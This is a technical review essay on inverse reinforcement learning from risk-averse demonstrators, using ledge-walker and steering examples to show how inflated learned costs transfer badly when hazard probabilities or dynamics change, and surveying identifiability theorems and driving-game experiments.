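Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained CVaR-averse experts to control three simulated robots whose rewards included random penalties. A running robot, for example, lost 70 points with probability 0.1 at each step above a speed limit. Given ten demonstrations, two methods that assume risk neutrality scored 1259 and 826 on this robot, compared with 2828 for copying the expert's actions and 3540 for the expert. Both methods also did worse than copying on the other two robots. The lower-scoring method used a model of the dynamics trained on risk-neutral data, which may explain much of its poor performance. The other method beat copying on two of three robots in a separate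 benchmark without the random penalties, so the experts' caution probably contributed to its failure, though the two benchmarks used different demonstrations.

An inflated accident cost is also harmless when the new accident probability falls within the exact range, provided the learner has found the right inflated cost. A walker who never makes mistakes shows only that an accident costs at least 300. At an accident probability of 0.1, which is within the range, a learner that settles on 300 values the icy route at 34 and wrongly takes it. It would need a figure above 460 to avoid that route.

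Outside the exact range, a wrong valuation leads to a wrong choice only if the detour's cost lies between the walker's value and the learner's. On the ice, the ledge-charge learner therefore chooses wrongly only if the detour costs between 32 and 104. If the detour had cost 10 everywhere, the accident-cost learner would have chosen correctly at every probability. The ledge-charge learner would have erred only at probabilities below 0.006, by taking the detour where the walker takes the short route. It makes the opposite, reckless error only when the detour costs more.

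Even where the choices are right, the fitted cost is a poor measure of how much the walker minds an accident. If a hospital used the figure of 1000 to decide how much to spend on preventing an otherwise certain accident, it would overspend tenfold.

### Copying the walker, or treating the ledge as forbidden

A program that copied the walker's actions would take the detour at all three new ledges. That would be right only on the ice, so the program would do no better than the ledge-charge learner and worse than the accident-cost learner. Arora and Doshi describe this weakness of copied policies when they argue for learning rewards instead.

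The copied policy fails because it ignores the accident probability and the cost of the detour, while both learners respond to these numbers but convert risk into cost at the wrong rate. The copy's caution also depends on the scene in which it was recorded. Here it errs on the side of safety because the recordings contain only detours. If they had come from the railed ledge, the copy would have walked straight onto the ice, while a learner could at least have taken the new danger into account.

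Another option is to treat the avoided ledge as forbidden. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers such constraints from demonstrations, usually with the reward already known. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a constraint excludes a state regardless of the transitions and rewards, whereas the effect of a penalty depends on both. A ban on the ledge would rule out the reckless walk across the ice, but it would also send the walker around the railed ledge and the crumbling ledge, as copying does. A ban on any risk of an accident would permit the railed ledge and produce the same choices as the inflated accident cost.

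Learned constraints can also contain assumptions about the training environment. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraint-learning methods recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failure states. Those states depend on how the system moves, so one can't safely reuse the constraint on a different system without further work.

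### Tests with simulated demonstrators

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of what happens when a learner assumes optimality but the demonstrator misjudges probabilities. The demonstrators moved around random grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and each move could slip sideways. Overconfident demonstrators planned as if the most likely outcome were more likely than it was. Underconfident demonstrators made the opposite error and took long routes around penalties they were unlikely to hit.

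The learner inferred a reward on the assumption that the demonstrator was optimal. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally with that reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. They used both a neural network that approximates planning and a nearly exact planner:

| Demonstrator | Neural-network planner | Nearly exact planner |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 98.1% |
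| Overconfident | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 98.9% |
| Noisy, with accurate probabilities | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| Noisy and underconfident | 86.7% | 92.1% |

Misjudged probabilities alone made almost no difference. Overconfidence wasn't the main cause of the 7.0% for the noisy overconfident demonstrator, since a noisy demonstrator with accurate probabilities did about as badly. That figure rose to 84.1% when the learner assumed Boltzmann noise instead.

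These results are weaker evidence about transfer than they appear. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well because the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, and a planner that knows where it is can go there and stay. A learner could therefore score highly while estimating the penalties quite wrongly. They also tested predictions in new grids, where the learner that assumed optimality correctly predicted about 61% of actions for optimal, overconfident and underconfident demonstrators alike. But they moved only the walls and kept the rewards the same, so they did not test how well the learner predicts actions when slips become more or less likely.

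Chan and colleagues simulated several biases, including pessimism and an illusion of control, in which people underestimate how random events are. They measured how much probability the learner assigned to the true reward, rather than scoring a plan, and found more damage. Treating a biased demonstrator as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior. Modeling the right type of bias helped, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

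Tuning β is not enough either. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compared a fixed β of 1, a fitted β and a perfect model of the bias, using simulated feedback with biases such as optimism and pessimism. Fitting β helped, but could not always account for systematic errors.

A newer simulation deals with attitudes to risk directly, though it uses stated preferences instead of demonstrations. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated users who compared the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians. Some users followed cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice in which people overweight rare events and mind losses more than they value equal gains. For these users, a learner that assumed expected utility chose worse actions in new scenes than one that modelled the bias, and more training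 data did not close the gap. The simpler learner did better for users who did maximise expected utility.

Tung and colleagues suggest that the simpler learner distorts the reward to explain the users' caution. Their measure can't confirm this, because it scores the chosen action by the user's own valuation. A learner with exactly the right reward would also lose points if it ignored risk when choosing actions. The preliminary experiment had no human participants and did not deliberately vary the chance of a collision.

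Their weighting function does show how such a learner could fail at a new hazard level. For the most risk-sensitive users, it raises a probability of 0.02 about sevenfold, to about 0.14, and roughly doubles a probability of 0.1, to 0.22, but slightly lowers a probability of 0.5, to 0.43. A cost fitted to accidents with a probability of 0.02 would therefore overstate the danger on the ice about threefold.

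No published experiment appears to have fitted a risk-neutral cost to risk-averse demonstrators and then changed only the hazard probability. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its demonstrators crossed four grids while obeying a strict rule against entering certain squares. One learner explained this behaviour with penalties added to the known reward, and another inferred the rule as a constraint. Yue and colleagues then raised the probability of a random move from 0.05 to 0.1. In the new grids, the penalties produced policies that entered the forbidden squares, while the inferred constraints kept the agent out.

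This resembles the ledge-charge learner's mistake on the ice, where a penalty just large enough for the training environment proved too small elsewhere. But here the demonstrators were following a rule, not weighing risks, and the reward for reaching the goal also rose, from 1 to between 2 and 15. Yue and colleagues show with a simple example that a change in rewards alone can make a penalty too small. If an unsafe path is worth 2 and a safe one is worth 1, a penalty slightly above 1 is enough to explain why the demonstrator takes the safe path. If the unsafe path becomes a little more rewarding and the safe one a little less, that penalty no longer deters the agent. The higher goal rewards might therefore have produced the unsafe policies even if the randomness had stayed at 0.05.

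## When the dynamics change

A cautious person's risk premium can change even when the probability of every chance event stays the same. The premium depends on how much worse some next states are than others, which depends on what the person can do after reaching them.

With CVaR at α = 0.2, following the lorry on the old road carried a premium of 8, because the driver faced a risk-measured cost of 10 if the lorry braked. Suppose the road now has a hard shoulder that the driver can swerve onto at a sure cost of 1. The lorry still brakes with probability 0.2, but its braking now costs the driver only 1. The nested CVaR of following falls from 10 to 1, and the premium falls from 8 to 0.8.

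A risk-neutral planner using the costs learned on the old road still assigns a cost of 8 to following the lorry. Its model includes the shoulder, which it will use, so its expected total cost for following is 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. It would therefore take another route with a cost of 5 to avoid the lorry, although the driver would accept a cost of at most 1 to do so.

### Two steering corrections

The crosswind example shows the same effect with a continuous choice. The effect could not appear with a single correction, because the driver could do nothing after the gust. With two corrections, the driver can use the second to correct for the first gust.

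The car starts at x₀ and moves according to

x₁ = x₀ + bu₀ + w₀ and x₂ = x₁ + bu₁ + w₁,

where b is the steering strength and both gusts have variance 1. The driver pays for effort and for the final position only:

Z = u₀² + u₁² + x₂².

The driver has entropic risk with θ = 0.5. We can solve the problem backwards. The last correction is the one-step problem again, so the driver steers as if the final position had a weight of q̂ = 2 instead of 1. The gain is 2b/(1 + 2b²), and the risk-measured cost of being at x₁ is Px₁² plus a constant, with

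P = 2 / (1 + 2b²).

P measures how much a drift at the halfway point matters to the driver. It is small when the steering is strong, because the driver can correct the drift with little effort.

For the first correction, P takes the place of q in the one-step formula. The driver steers as if the weight on x₁² were

P̂ = P / (1 − 0.5P) = 1/b²,

which gives a first gain of 1/(2b).

Suppose a risk-neutral learner observes this driver at b = 1. It is given the weight on effort and can choose a weight on the squared position after each step. The last gain, 2/3, requires a final weight of 2. With that weight, the learner's own P is 2/3, which is too small to produce the first gain of 0.5. That gain requires a total weight of 1 on x₁², so the learner adds an intermediate weight of 1/3. These two weights reproduce both corrections exactly, even though the driver's own cost has no term for the halfway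 position.

Here is what happens when the steering strength changes and the wind does not:

| Steering strength b | Intermediate cost needed to fit the driver | Driver's first gain | Learner's first gain | Last gain, driver and learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 10/17 ≈ 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 10/29 ≈ 0.34 | 0.44 |

The learner overcorrects when control is strong and undercorrects when it is weak. Its intermediate cost represents the premium on the first gust, P̂ − P, which is 1/(b²(1 + 2b²)). Doubling the steering strength divides that premium by twelve, and halving the strength multiplies it by eight, but the learner keeps it at 1/3. The driver's first correction cancels half the drift at all three strengths (a coincidence of these numbers), while the learner's cancels 29% at half strength, 50% at the original strength and 69%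 at double strength.

The final weight of 2, however, transfers exactly. Nobody can correct anything after the last gust, so the premium at that step depends only on q, θ and the wind, none of which has changed. So an inflated cost can be right at one step and wrong at another within the same task.

The errors make the part of the driver's risk that depends on the drift only 17% higher than necessary at b = 0.5 and 14% higher at b = 2. Copying the first gain of 0.5 and then choosing the last correction well would raise it by 25% and 100%, so the learned cost still transfers better than the copied correction. But at b = 2, a planner that used the driver's true costs and ignored risk would have a first gain of 0.22, which is closer to the driver's 0.25 than the learner's 0.34 is. Strong steering leaves little reason for caution before the last gust, but the learned cost still reflects caution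 from a car that was harder to control.

### Ambiguity and a wrong model

A second, risk-neutral driver could have true costs equal to those the learner found, 2 for the final position and 1/3 for the halfway position. At b = 1 this driver makes the same corrections as the cautious one, so the learner infers the same costs from both. It then predicts the second driver correctly at every steering strength, but predicts the first driver wrongly at b = 0.5 and b = 2. More data from b = 1 would not help, because the two drivers' data are identical there.

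Given the learner's form of cost and a known cost of effort, only one pair of weights fits here. The error for the cautious driver therefore comes entirely from misspecification, not from ambiguity.

Partial identifiability is a different problem, and it arises even when the learner's behaviour model is right. Suppose the driver is risk-neutral and the true costs cover only effort and final position, each with weight 1. Let the learner use any cost that depends on position and steering. It can then add hx₁² to the true cost at the halfway point and subtract h(x₀ + u₀)² from the cost of the first correction. At b = 1 the driver aims at x₀ + u₀, so the two terms cancel on average, apart from a constant, and the fit is perfect for every h.

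At b = 2 the driver aims at x₀ + 2u₀, but the credit still depends on x₀ + u₀, so the two no longer cancel. The predicted first gain is (0.4 + h)/(1.8 + 3h), which gives the correct value of 0.22 at h = 0. A learner that had inferred h = 1 would predict 0.29, and one that had inferred h = −0.4 would predict no steering.

Restricting the form of the cost can remove the ambiguity, as the two position weights did, but the remaining weights still include the cautious driver's premium.

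### What the theorems say about small changes

Skalse and Abate determine the extent of the ambiguity. They assume finitely many states and actions, policies that depend only on the current state, and unlimited data. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state.

According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, two rewards produce the same Boltzmann behaviour exactly when they differ by a combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states while leaving the expected reward of each action unchanged. Neither change affects how policies rank by expected reward in the training environment, so a learner with the right model can use any reward that produces the observed behaviour there.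 The same holds for the maximum causal entropy model. Under exact optimality, even the full set of optimal actions generally determines only the best policies, not the ranking of the others.

Skalse and Abate point out that the guarantee still holds if the demonstrator starts somewhere else. It does not hold if the transitions change, or if the discount factor changes and actions affect the next state at all. Theorem 53 strengthens the earlier result about changed transition probabilities. It shows that, for any behaviour model that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, even a tiny change to the transitions in a single state is enough for every set of tied rewards to contain rewards as far apart as the distance measure allows.

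That measure, called a STARC metric, first removes from each reward whatever the two changes could have added. It then scales the rewards to the same length and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if their rankings are opposite.

A tiny change in the transitions can make a learner choose a different route from the walker it learned from. A risk-neutral walker at the training ledge, for example, values the short route at 6 and the detour at 10. A learner could explain the walker by an accident cost of 5000 and a credit of 100 for every safe crossing, since 4 + 0.02 × 5000 − 0.98 × 100 is also 6. If the accident probability rises from 0.02 to 0.021, the short route's value rises to 6.1 for the walker but to 11.1 for the learner, so the learner takes the detour. With a larger accident cost and a larger credit, an even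 smaller change in the probability would have the same effect.

The data permit such a strange cost, but a learner need not pick it. A penalty on large parameters would count heavily against 5000 and a credit of 100. The theorem implies that any protection has to come from such a preference or from a restriction on the costs, because the demonstrations cannot provide it.

A related theorem concerns transitions that the learner gets wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, suppose that the demonstrator plans with one set of transition probabilities and the learner assumes another. For the same wide class of behaviour models, no difference between the two is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. (They call rewards at that distance nearly orthogonal, though by their formula the angle is 60 degrees.)

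This comes close to describing caution, since a walker with CVaR at α = 0.1 acts as if the accident probability were 0.2. But the theorem applies only if the demonstrator's probabilities stay the same whatever the costs are, as they do for a risk-neutral walker who believes that accidents happen one time in five. The CVaR walker has no such fixed belief and would overweight safe crossings instead if those became the costly outcome.

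### Risk-averse demonstrators in the theorems

Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves the analysis of risk-averse demonstrators to further work, and names prospect theory as one model to try. Its general conditions still settle the question, because they cover every way a demonstrator might depart from the learner's model.

Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann learner is sure to recover a reward with the right optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator gives every action some probability and its most likely actions are always the ones with the best expected value. Many demonstrators meet this condition, including some whose mistakes follow no Boltzmann formula. The cautious walker fails it when the short route has the lower expected cost, because the detour is still the walker's most likely action. To be sure of recovering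 the right ranking of all policies, the learner can be wrong only about β. For a learner that uses the maximum causal entropy model, the same guarantee allows an error only in the weight on randomness. The model of exact optimality tolerates no misspecification.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a Boltzmann learner's error stays within a given distance exactly when the demonstrator behaves like a Boltzmann agent whose reward is within that distance of the true one. For a cautious demonstrator with nested risk, we already know that this other reward is −ĉ, where ĉ is the true cost c* plus the risk premium. The distance between ĉ and c* therefore measures how badly caution misleads the learner.

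The distance at the training ledge is 1, the maximum, because the environment contains one decision and the true and altered costs rank its two routes in opposite orders. The short route has a true cost of 6 and an altered cost of 24, while the detour has a cost of 10 in both cases.

The walker can still get a good outcome despite this result, since the metric compares rewards by the policies they favour under expected value. A risk-neutral robot given the walker's true costs would take the ledge, which costs 24 by the walker's own measure, but given the altered costs it would take the detour, which costs 10 and is what the walker wants. Recovering c* helps only someone who also recovers the risk measure or wants to know how much the walker minds accidents.

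Very slight caution can also produce the maximum distance. Suppose the detour costs 6.01 and the walker has α = 0.99, which is almost risk-neutral. The walker's value for the short route is then about 6.02 instead of 6, just enough to reverse the ranking. With β = 1, this changes the frequency of detours by about half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behaviour model is robust to such small perturbations, because nearly identical behaviour can come from opposite rewards. In this example, though, the two routes differ by only 0.01 in expected cost, so the wrong ranking hardly matters. The metric does not reflect how small this difference is, because it rescales every reward to the same length.

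### What a narrower class of costs can do

The strongest negative results apply when the learner can choose any possible reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the results might not hold for a smaller class of rewards if the restriction removes every counterexample. They give the example of rewards on a single transition, where the discount factor does not affect which policy is best. Limiting rewards to functions of states and actions does not remove every counterexample, as the charge and credit in the steering example showed.

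*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a tighter restriction, in which rewards depend only on the state. It looks for a condition on the rank of the transition dynamics under which the recovered reward transfers. It calls transfer perfect if the learned reward yields the same optimal policy as the true one under every set of dynamics considered. Results like these assume that the demonstrator is optimal for the true reward by the learner's definition of optimality.

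No pair of position weights could meet that standard for the cautious driver, because the intermediate weight has to be 2.67 at one steering strength and 0.03 at another. However, the narrow class removes the ambiguity, so a small change in the dynamics causes a small error in the correction rather than the sudden reversal that the theorems allow. If the steering strength rises by 10%, from 1 to 1.1, the driver's first gain falls to 0.455 and the learner's to 0.478, an error of about 5%.

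The single-expert guarantee from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also assumes that the behaviour model is correct. When the model is wrong, the prediction starts to become inaccurate as soon as the steering changes, as the cautious driver's 5% error shows.

### When a better behaviour model gives a better cost

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They ask whether a nearly correct behaviour model gives a nearly correct reward. Their first result is negative. With continuous actions, one can always construct a demonstrator who is very close to the learner's model but causes a large error in the inferred reward. The construction is contrived, since it alters the demonstrator's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions that happen to be in the dataset.

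Their main result gives conditions that exclude such cases. Let η* be the true reward parameters and η̂ the fitted ones. The bound is

E‖η̂ − η*‖² ≤ (2/κ) × D.

D is the KL divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and those the learner's model gives at the true parameters, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. It is zero when the model is right. The constant κ comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the parameters, curves downwards by at least κ everywhere. The best-fitting η* must also be unique.

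For a cautious demonstrator on the ledge, the bound can be nearly tight or very loose, depending on how consistently the demonstrator acts. Suppose the accident cost is the only unknown and lies between 0 and 1000. The learner infers 1000 instead of 100, an error of 900. For the inconsistent walker with β = 0.1, D is about 0.34 and the bound allows an error of 1030. For the consistent walker with β = 1, it allows an error of about 155,000, because a walker who almost always takes the detour leaves the likelihood nearly unchanged as the accident cost rises, so κ is close to zero.

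If the learner can also add a ledge charge, the uniqueness assumption fails and the bound no longer applies. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems and that distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. The ledge example supports both objections, since parameters with errors as different as 900 and 18 fit the walker's behavior equally well.

Log-concavity is harder to judge. Hong and colleagues explain it as a kind of consistency, in which an action that loses appeal as a parameter rises never regains it. They admit that even a nearly optimal demonstrator can violate it. In their example, on a three-by-three grid, going up is best for low and high values of the reward but not in between.

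Caution creates further violations of the assumption. In the earlier example, the walker might fall, with probability 0.02, or twist an ankle at a cost of 20, with probability 0.09. While a fall costs less than 20, the worst tenth of outcomes includes every twisted ankle but only half the falls. Once a fall costs more than 20, the worst tenth includes all the falls, so the CVaR of the short route rises twice as fast with the cost of a fall. This makes the logarithm of the detour's probability bend upwards at 20, where the assumption requires it to curve down.

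This matters little, because the bound can hold even when a cautious demonstrator violates the log-concavity condition. The published proof requires log-concavity of both the demonstrator and the learner's model, and it has a gap because it treats an average over actions chosen at η* as a divergence evaluated at η̂. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound and assumes log-concavity only for the learner's model. That model's average log-likelihood peaks at η̂, so by log-concavity it is lower at η* by at least (κ/2)‖η̂ − η*‖². This difference can't exceed D, because even a perfect fit would improve on η* by at most D.

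The bound also supports the idea that slight caution distorts the inferred cost only slightly. Hong and colleagues show that, for a demonstrator with mistaken beliefs about the transitions, D is at most proportional to the total error in the believed probabilities. D concerns only the true parameters, so we can apply this result to a demonstrator with nested CVaR by treating the least favourable distribution at those parameters as the mistaken belief. The absolute differences between that distribution and the true one sum to at most 2(1 − α). The squared error in the cost parameters therefore shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − α as the demonstrator approaches risk neutrality, provided κ stays fixed. However, the multiplier can be very large because it contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is 2500 at the discount factor of 0.98 that Hong and colleagues used in their grid experiments.

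Those experiments did not include a risk-averse demonstrator. In three small grids, where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, simulated demonstrators could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3. Some underestimated how often they would slip, which is closer to the opposite of caution. In a lunar landing game, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad, first from simulated pilots and then from a policy trained to imitate ten people. In every experiment, the error in the reward was small when the model was close to the demonstrator, and it grew less than proportionally as the two diverged. But each experiment had only one unknown parameter, so the learner had little chance to confuse one cost with another.

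Hong and colleagues also make no claim about transfer. They measure error in the parameters because they cannot bound how badly a policy will do in a new environment without knowing that environment, and some dynamics amplify even small differences between two rewards. For every car in the steering example, the learner's weight is too large by 1 on the final position and by 1/3 on the halfway position. But the first steering correction is exact at b = 1, 41% too weak at b = 0.5 and 38% too strong at b = 2.

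## Telling risk aversion from cost

A walker who detours around the ledge may be averse to risk, or may put the cost of an accident at 1000 instead of 100. The walker may also dislike being near ledges, overestimate the chance of an accident, or follow a strict safety rule. All five explanations fit the detours at the training ledge, but they predict different behaviour when an accident becomes impossible, more likely or certain.

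The table shows the highest sure cost the walker would accept for the detour under each explanation. The short route still has a cost of 4 in time and effort, and an accident has a cost of 100 except in the third row.

| Explanation | Accident impossible | Probability 0.02 | Probability 0.1 | Accident certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion: CVaR at α = 0.1 | 4 | 24 | 104 | 104 |
| Risk aversion: entropic, θ ≈ 0.084 | 4 | 24 | 52 | 104 |
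| An accident really costs 1000 | 4 | 24 | 104 | 1004 |
| Being near the ledge costs 18 | 22 | 24 | 32 | 122 |
| Belief that multiplies the odds of an accident by 12.25 | 4 | 24 | 62 | 104 |
| Fixed belief that one walk in five ends in an accident | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Rule against using the ledge | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Rule against any chance of an accident | 4 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

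Risk aversion has no effect when an accident is impossible or certain, because the outcome doesn't depend on chance. Whatever their risk measure, a walker with the true costs accepts a detour cost of at most 4 to avoid a ledge with a railing, and at most 104 to avoid a certain accident. Accepting more than 4 at the railing suggests that the walker dislikes ledges or believes the railing doesn't work, and accepting much more than 104 to avoid a certain accident suggests that they consider the accident itself costlier.

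A similar limit applies when the accident is uncertain. Neither CVaR nor entropic risk can exceed the worst possible cost, which is 104 on the short route. Risk aversion or pessimism alone therefore can't explain why a walker accepts a cost of 150 to avoid a 2% chance of an accident.

Some pairs of walkers are hard to tell apart. The CVaR walker and the walker for whom an accident costs 1000 have the same price at every probability up to 0.1, so a researcher who only made the ledge safer would never see them differ. The entropic walker and the one who exaggerates the odds have the same price at both extremes. Their prices differ by at most about 13 at intermediate probabilities, so telling them apart would take precise measurements there.

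A finite number of observations cannot distinguish a strict rule from a very high cost. A walker who pays 1000 to avoid the training ledge may be following a rule, or may put the cost of an accident at 50,000. If the walker still pays after the price of the detour is raised, that can rule out 50,000, but a cost of 5 million would remain possible.

### Three choices that rule out risk neutrality

We don't need to know the walker's exact prices to rule out every risk-neutral explanation based on an accident cost and a ledge charge. Three choices are enough:

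- At the ledge with a railing, the walker takes the short route when the detour costs 6.
- When an accident is certain, the walker takes the short route when the detour costs 200.
- At the training ledge, the walker takes the detour when it costs 10.

Let x be the accident cost and y the charge for being near the ledge. The choice at the railing means that y is below 2, and the choice with a certain accident means that x + y is below 196. For a risk-neutral walker with these costs, the expected cost of the short route at the training ledge would be less than 4 + 0.02 × 194 + 2 = 9.88. This walker would take the short route rather than the detour, which costs 10, contrary to the third choice.

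The same choices rule out both safety rules and the fixed belief that one walk in five ends in an accident. They remain consistent with risk aversion, and with beliefs that exaggerate the odds of an accident but still recognise when one is impossible or certain. These conclusions depend on the walker understanding each ledge, having the same costs at all three and never choosing by mistake. A Boltzmann walker sometimes does choose by mistake, so the researcher would have to observe each choice many times.

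We can tell risk aversion from an inflated accident cost by varying both the accident probability and the cost of the detour. If the detour always cost 10 and only the accident probability changed, the choices of a walker who never made mistakes would reveal only the probability at which they start to detour. That probability is 0.006 for both the CVaR walker and the walker with an accident cost of 1,000. For the entropic walker it is about 0.0044, which a risk-neutral walker with an accident cost of about 1,380 would match. So when the detour's cost is fixed, some inflated accident cost always explains the choices at every ledge.

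### Risk aversion and pessimistic belief

Using a coherent risk measure is equivalent to preparing for the worst distribution in its risk envelope, so observers can't fully infer a person's beliefs from their choices. At the training ledge, the envelope for CVaR at α = 0.1 contains every accident probability from 0 to 0.2. A walker who thinks any probability in this range is possible and prepares for the worst would make the same choices there as a risk-averse walker who knows that the probability is 0.02.

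A walker with a single pessimistic belief is easier to detect. Suppose the accidents come from falling rocks, and we offer the walker a bet that costs 100 if no rock falls, for an expected cost of 98. A walker who believes that rocks fall a fifth of the time values the bet at 80 and prefers it to a sure cost of 90. The CVaR walker values it at 100 and chooses the sure cost, because the worst tenth of outcomes are now all cases where no rock falls. This is the same reversal as in the Ellsberg paradox.

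The risk-averse walker and the walker who considers every probability from 0 to 0.2 both value the bet at 100, so it doesn't distinguish them. The researcher can distinguish them by convincing both that the probability is 0.02. The walker who was unsure of the odds should then take the short route, whose expected cost is only 6, while the risk-averse walker should continue to detour.

The difference affects how to help the walker. A guide who knows the true odds should take a misinformed walker along the ledge, which has the lower expected cost, but should take a risk-averse walker around it.

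### Drivers after the danger has passed

Researchers can't stage guaranteed accidents on a real road, but they can watch drivers after the uncertainty is over. Majumdar and colleagues built a driving game around this idea. Ten participants had to use a joystick to follow a simulated car closely without overtaking it. Every two seconds, the lead car began one of five manoeuvres at random and continued it until the next. It kept its normal speed with probability 0.65, moved sideways with probability 0.3, and sped up or slowed down with probability 0.025 each. A bar on the screen counted down to the next manoeuvre.

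Majumdar and colleagues divided each two-second cycle into a "react" phase, the 1.7 seconds after the lead car chose its manoeuvre, and a "prepare" phase, the 0.3 seconds before its next choice. In the react phase, the driver knows what the lead car is doing, so the best response depends only on the costs. Standard IRL can infer the cost weights from this phase without a model of risk.

The prepare phase then reveals the driver's attitude to risk. The learner uses the costs to work out how well the driver could respond to each of the five manoeuvres from any given gap. The gap the driver chooses then shows how much weight the driver gives each manoeuvre. Suppose that falling back another metre from the chosen gap would cost 1 now, save 10 if the lead car slowed down, and otherwise make no difference. A driver who is indifferent to that extra metre is treating a slowdown as having a probability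 of 0.1, four times its actual probability.

Each choice rules out some probability distributions, and the learner keeps all the others as its estimate of the risk envelope. For the most cautious driver, who dropped back sharply before each new manoeuvre, the estimate consisted almost entirely of distributions in which the lead car was very likely to slow down.

Majumdar and colleagues then predicted the gap between the cars on a separate minute of driving. The risk-neutral predictor took expectations under the lead car's actual probabilities. It apparently used the cost weights from the react phase, unlike the risk-neutral model in the later study by Singh and colleagues, which had its own weights and so could explain some of the caution through cost. The prediction errors were:

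| Participant | Risk-sensitive model | Risk-neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 5.7 |

Each number combines the errors over a two-second cycle. For participant 1, the most cautious driver, the fall from 9.1 to 6.7 means a typical error of about 1.5 metres instead of 2. The risk-sensitive model did better for eight of the ten participants, although for three of them the difference was 0.3 or less. One of the two exceptions was participant 8, whom Majumdar and colleagues describe as risk-neutral. Sideways position had little to do with the danger of hitting the lead car, and the two models predicted it about equally well for most drivers.

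For participant 9, the risk-sensitive model's error was twice the risk-neutral model's. The estimated envelope covered almost every possible distribution, so the model predicted a driver who prepares for the worst manoeuvre. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that this participant may have needed more training data. The learner starts with every distribution and removes only those inconsistent with the observed driving, so too little evidence can look like extreme risk aversion. Including participant 9 nearly eliminates the risk-sensitive model's overall advantage, with an average error of 5.9 compared with 6.0 for the risk-neutral model. Without participant 9, the averages are 5.2 and 6.0.

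### Does the driving game separate cost from risk?

The game is better at separating cost from risk attitude and belief than at separating risk attitude from belief. Participants didn't know the lead car's probabilities. They had one minute, or 30 manoeuvres, to get used to its erratic driving. With a slowdown probability of 0.025, a participant had a 47% chance of seeing no slowdowns in that minute. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have been responding to unknown odds instead of known ones.

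The envelope of a risk-averse driver who knows the odds normally includes the actual distribution, in which slowdowns are rare. If the most cautious driver's estimated envelope excludes that distribution, a mistaken belief explains the driver's behaviour at least as well as risk aversion does. Even the risk-sensitive model underestimated how far this driver dropped back. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the driver may have overestimated how sharply the lead car would slow down, which would be a mistake about the hazard's severity, not its probability.

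The method for separating cost from caution assumes that drivers don't begin preparing for the next manoeuvre until 0.3 seconds before it. A driver who drops back earlier does so during the react phase, where the learner attributes all behaviour to cost. The countdown helped participants time their preparations. Majumdar and colleagues expect that without it, risk-averse drivers might keep a large, constant distance. The gap would then be the same in both phases, and the learner could attribute it to a preference for a lot of space.

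Very cautious drivers also provide little evidence about the cost of a collision. The feature that penalises overtaking has almost no effect unless the cars are nearly level, so a driver who always stays well back would behave the same for a wide range of weights on it. If the learner underestimates this weight, it has to overestimate the probability of a slowdown to explain why the driver stays so far back.

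Majumdar and colleagues also describe a one-step method that learns only the products of cost weights and probabilities. These products are enough to predict choices when the hazard stays the same. At the ledge, for example, 0.2 × 100 and 0.02 × 1000 both equal 20. They note that separating the two factors may help the method generalise to new situations.

### Learning a utility from several environments

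Lazzati and Metelli study the reverse problem, in which the learner already knows the reward and has to find the utility function that describes the demonstrator's attitude to risk. They prove that observing the demonstrator in a single environment is generally not enough for several different uses of the inferred utility function.

When two utility functions both explain the demonstrations, they can still predict different behaviour under new transition probabilities (Proposition 4.1) or new rewards (Proposition 4.2). Proposition 4.3 shows that the choice between them can matter even in the original environment. A policy that is optimal under one utility can score at least 1 below the best policy under the other, on a scale from 0 to the number of steps. This can happen because a utility that makes the demonstrated policy optimal may also make a much worse policy optimal. Someone who only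 wants to imitate the demonstrator can avoid this problem by copying the policy directly. Proposition 4.4 shows that the two utilities can also assign the same policy values that differ by 1.

Proposition 4.5 shows that the learner can identify the utility function exactly if it sees all the optimal deterministic policies in every possible environment with at least three states, two actions and two steps.

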